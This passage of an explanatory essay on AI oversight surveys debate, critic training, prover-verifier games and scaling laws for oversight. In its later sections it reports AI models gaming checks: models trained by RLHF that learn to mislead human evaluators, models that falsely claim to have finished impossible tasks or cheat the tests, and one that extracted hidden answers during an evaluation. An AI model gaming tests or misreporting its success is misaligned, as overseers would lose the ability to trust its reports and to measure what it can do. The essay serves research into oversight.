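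| Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

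The last two changes could be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points and its false alarm rate hardly changed. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs succeeded, since it is almost the same in the third and fourth rows. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this. Once given the critic's opinion, those judges also checked the answer far less often and tended to summarise the opinion instead.

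With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. But the judges did just as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, so the back-and-forth that is essential in the prime-counting example added nothing measurable here. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, which makes the experiment better evidence for using critics than for using debate.

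Some judges may be too weak to follow an argument between two capable opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which the advisers instead work through their disagreement together, step by step, and the judge checks the result. It reports that this method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did about 3 to 4 per cent worse than debate for two stronger judges. The comparison used a single pair of advisers.

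People may use debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. The human judges lacked background knowledge rather than access to a document that the debaters could read. About half of them started with a false belief about the subject. After reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is a real improvement but only 7.6 points above chance. Consultancy made no significant difference.

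Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance. Most other set-ups showed no gain comparable to the human judges'.

### Elo ratings and the capability gap

These experiments compare particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap between the two grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, a rating that chess players calculate from wins and losses. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, a player's expected chance of winning is

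*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player who is 200 points behind should win about 24 per cent of games, and one who is 400 points behind about 9 per cent.

They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. By fitting lines to these results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

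| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

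The estimate of 51.7 per cent for debate means that the judge has learned almost nothing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. This is true even though the estimate is far higher than the rest. More encouragingly, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, however, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, though each one was no harder to spot.

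The figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that developers can bridge the gap in whatever number of steps works best. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each figure is the estimated chance that every step succeeds.

The models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data Engels and colleagues collected, which came from simple games and models that are now old. They are more useful as evidence that the type of task matters a great deal than as predictions of the success rate in any real case.

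### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob won the prime-counting debate because he knew which half contained the error. In December 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can avoid losing this way by building a long argument with an error that neither debater can find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose *N* is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, and Alice claims that *N* is prime because no smaller number above 1 divides it. She only needs to rule out divisors up to the square root of *N*, so she splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob can use a fast test to show that *N* is not prime, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But there is no known fast way to tell which half contains the factor. If Bob challenges the wrong half, Alice has a true claim to defend and wins. If he challenges the right one,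 she splits it again, and he would have to guess correctly about 3,300 times in a row to win.

In this case Bob could tell the judge to run the same fast test. Most disputed questions have no such test, and a dishonest debater could also say "there must be a mistake somewhere" about a sound argument. If judges accept that objection, honest debaters will lose when their arguments are long, but rejecting it lets dishonest debaters win with long, flawed arguments.

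*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the second model's task. The first model, the prover, still breaks the argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can win only by showing that one of these estimates is too high or too low.

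A simplified example shows why this helps. An argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives every step a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover could change this only by pointing to a step whose estimate is wrong, but it has no better estimates because it can't tell which step is false either.

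The same treatment would defeat a correct 1,000-step argument if the estimator could not distinguish it from the flawed one. The theorem therefore applies only to questions for which the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion stays the same when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. An argument based on several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain in which every step has to be correct may not be. The theorem also assumes that the two models have comparable computing power and that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. Nobody has shown that the important arguments about whether an AI system is safe are stable.

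### Persuasive models and human judges

None of these schemes works if the debaters can talk the judge out of the right answer on the last small question. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion human debaters. People who judge such systems will therefore face more persuasive arguments than they are used to hearing from humans.

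Both sides in a debate can use persuasive skill, so the judge's accuracy depends on whether that skill helps the true side more. It did in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but companies had trained those models to be honest, which may have made them unusually bad at defending falsehoods. The judges could also rely on verified quotations. In consultancy, one model argues for its answer and no opponent protects the judge by arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a conversational model has the same structure.

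Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might do better than one judge. Carro and colleagues tested weighted voting among people, and group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Groups of model judges did not improve significantly, however many there were. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started wrong switched to the right one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

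Judges can also decline to rule when they are unsure. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. The other questions could go to a slower check, as in the two-threshold rule. But the judges in this study could not read the story being debated. The confidence threshold would need testing again on judges who lack the skill to follow the argument, since a persuasive debater could make them confident and wrong.

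## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its checker?

Developers also use checkers' verdicts to train the producer, which changes the errors the checker has to catch. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, including the wrong answers it misses, so a miss rate measured before training may underestimate how often the checker misses errors afterwards.

Suppose a model writes answers in two styles, plain and polished, and 20 per cent of the answers in each style are wrong. The checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers in both styles, but it accepts 30 per cent of wrong plain answers and 80 per cent of wrong polished ones. Overall, it accepts 78 per cent of plain answers and 88 per cent of polished ones.

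At first, one answer in ten is polished. In each round of training, the developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to write more like them. If this changes how often the model uses each style but not how often it is right, each round multiplies the ratio of polished to plain answers by 0.88/0.78, or about 1.13.

| | Before training | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
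| Polished answers | 10% | 55% | 93% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Answers accepted | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| Miss rate | 35% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9% | 14% | 18% |

The developer sees the acceptance rate rise and may conclude that the model has improved. The checker judges each style as well as it did before, so if the developer retested it on the model's wrong answers from before training, it would still miss 35 per cent of them.

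The shift in style also weakens the incentive to be right. A correct plain answer is 60 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong plain answer, but for polished answers the difference is only 10 points.

Freivalds' bound would still hold if a producer were trained to pass the check, but a proof kernel with a bug might become unreliable, since a producer rewarded for accepted proofs can also get the reward by exploiting the bug.

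### Training on human ratings

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human checkers. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, small and old by today's standards. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A reward model scored it by imitating human judgements, either of such arguments or of chatbot answers in general. The other model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

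People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| | Stories, ratings of arguments | Stories, general ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs that people approved, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
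| Wrong human verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they did not rise because the model failed different problems. People also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

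After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so the human checkers relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the checker wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but often failed the checker's first test.

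Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. A detector that finds planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise unintentionally during training.

The evidence from the stories has a serious weakness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to argue well but not to answer correctly.

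When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They repeated only the version with general ratings and did not repeat the human study. The missing text may not explain the whole original result, because when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

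According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said that the limited information was intentional and imitated realistic human evaluation, but their paper does not mention it. The human miss rates still show that people accepted more of the trained models' errors. They are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when a model could get more reward by being right, but they are more relevant to tasks that the producer cannot do.

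### False reports of success

Before GPT-5.5's release, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave it an impossible programming task. OpenAI reports in GPT-5.5's system card that the model falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. Bowkis and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic, that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

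Suppose one job in five is impossible and a model completes all the others. If it claims success on 29 per cent of the impossible jobs, about 7 per cent of its success reports are false. If it claims success on 7 per cent of the impossible jobs, fewer than 2 per cent of its success reports are false.

These rates depend heavily on what the testers count as deception. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition reduced the rate on an impossible coding task from 57 to 2.1 per cent. The figures also do not show how often models make false claims in ordinary work, or that training against a checker caused the false claims. But they are reason enough not to accept a model's report of success as proof.

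Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

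| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest could be too high if some cheating went undetected.

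METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch. If future models seem to misbehave less, it will be harder to tell whether they have become more honest or have learned to avoid detection. Training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

### Training a critic against the producer

One way to protect a weak checker is to train a critic alongside the producer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed the same throughout training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

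When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising while the verdicts became less accurate, and eventually the share of problems it solved fell. In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge ruled. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With this change, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

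Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The gain from the critic is small, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs. They think that without some such restriction, models trained with debate would probably learn to exploit the judge. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious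 objections.

### Learning to write solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, retrained the checker as the producer changed. A small model, the checker, learned to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. A larger model then learned two roles, and in both it was rewarded for solutions the checker judged correct. The solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The checker then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeated.

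Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate, but accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the larger model trained only to get correct answers.

Human readers with little time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. When the large model was instead trained only for correct answers, readers made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model.

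However, readers became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model whose errors were harder for people to spot. The benefit therefore depends on using the model in its helpful role. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the checker and to reward the two roles correctly. The experiment does not show whether solutions would remain easy to check on problems without known answers.

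### Checking the checker's criticisms

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, applies the idea to whole proofs. The company trained a checker to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded scores that matched those of human experts. To stop the checker from inventing flaws, the company trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made that verdict part of the first checker's reward.

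The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores stayed as accurate. But the second checker also supplied these quality ratings, so the first checker may partly have learned to satisfy the second.

The developers then used the first checker to train a model to write proofs. The model had to assess its own proofs, and received a higher reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming that a proof was correct. As its proofs became harder to judge, the developers ran the first checker many times on each one, used the second checker to confirm reported flaws, and trained the first checker on the resulting labels. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labels.

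With a lot of computation for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. This is good evidence that training a producer against a learned proof checker can work. The second checker mainly protects against false alarms, though, by rejecting wrong criticisms. When the first checker misses a flaw, the second has no criticism to examine. If every run misses the same flaw, the proof is automatically labeled correct, and training reinforces the error.

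### Guarantees against a producer that adapts

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove what a checker can achieve when the producer reacts to its verdicts. They assume that the checker chooses from a given set of rules for judging reasoning steps, that one of these rules is always right, and that each step can be judged from the problem and the earlier steps alone. They also assume that an expert supplies the correct verdicts during training.

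Suppose there are 1,024 rules. The checker follows the majority of those that have not yet been wrong. Each time the majority errs, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so the checker makes at most ten mistakes, whatever steps the producer writes.

Some of the ten mistakes may be misses. A checker that must never miss an error can accept a step only if every remaining rule accepts it. In the worst case, it raises 1,023 false alarms before only the right rule is left. Allowing one miss reduces the total in that case to one mistake, because each rule rejects a different argument and the miss reveals which rule is right.

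Balcan and colleagues then use the checker to improve a weak producer. If a producer has a 50 per cent chance of getting each step right, it completes a 20-step solution correctly about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker and up to 15 tries at each step, the chance of getting stuck at some point in the solution is about 0.06 per cent. A learned checker is imperfect, so the combined system sometimes gives a wrong solution or answers "I don't know". The theorem bounds how often each happens, and the bound on wrong solutions depends on how many misses the checker can make while learning.

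The checker has to train on how the producer responds to the checker's own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a producer that proposes a particular bad step only after the checker has wrongly rejected a good one. That bad step would never appear in records of the producer working with a perfect checker, so a checker trained on those records could later accept it.

The limit on mistakes during training holds even if the producer changes its whole strategy, as long as the expert keeps correcting the checker. The guarantee for the finished system holds without the expert, but only if the producer stays fixed. The producer may still react to feedback within a problem, but the guarantee does not cover further training to satisfy the finished checker. On fuzzy tasks, the checker would also learn any systematic errors in the expert's verdicts.
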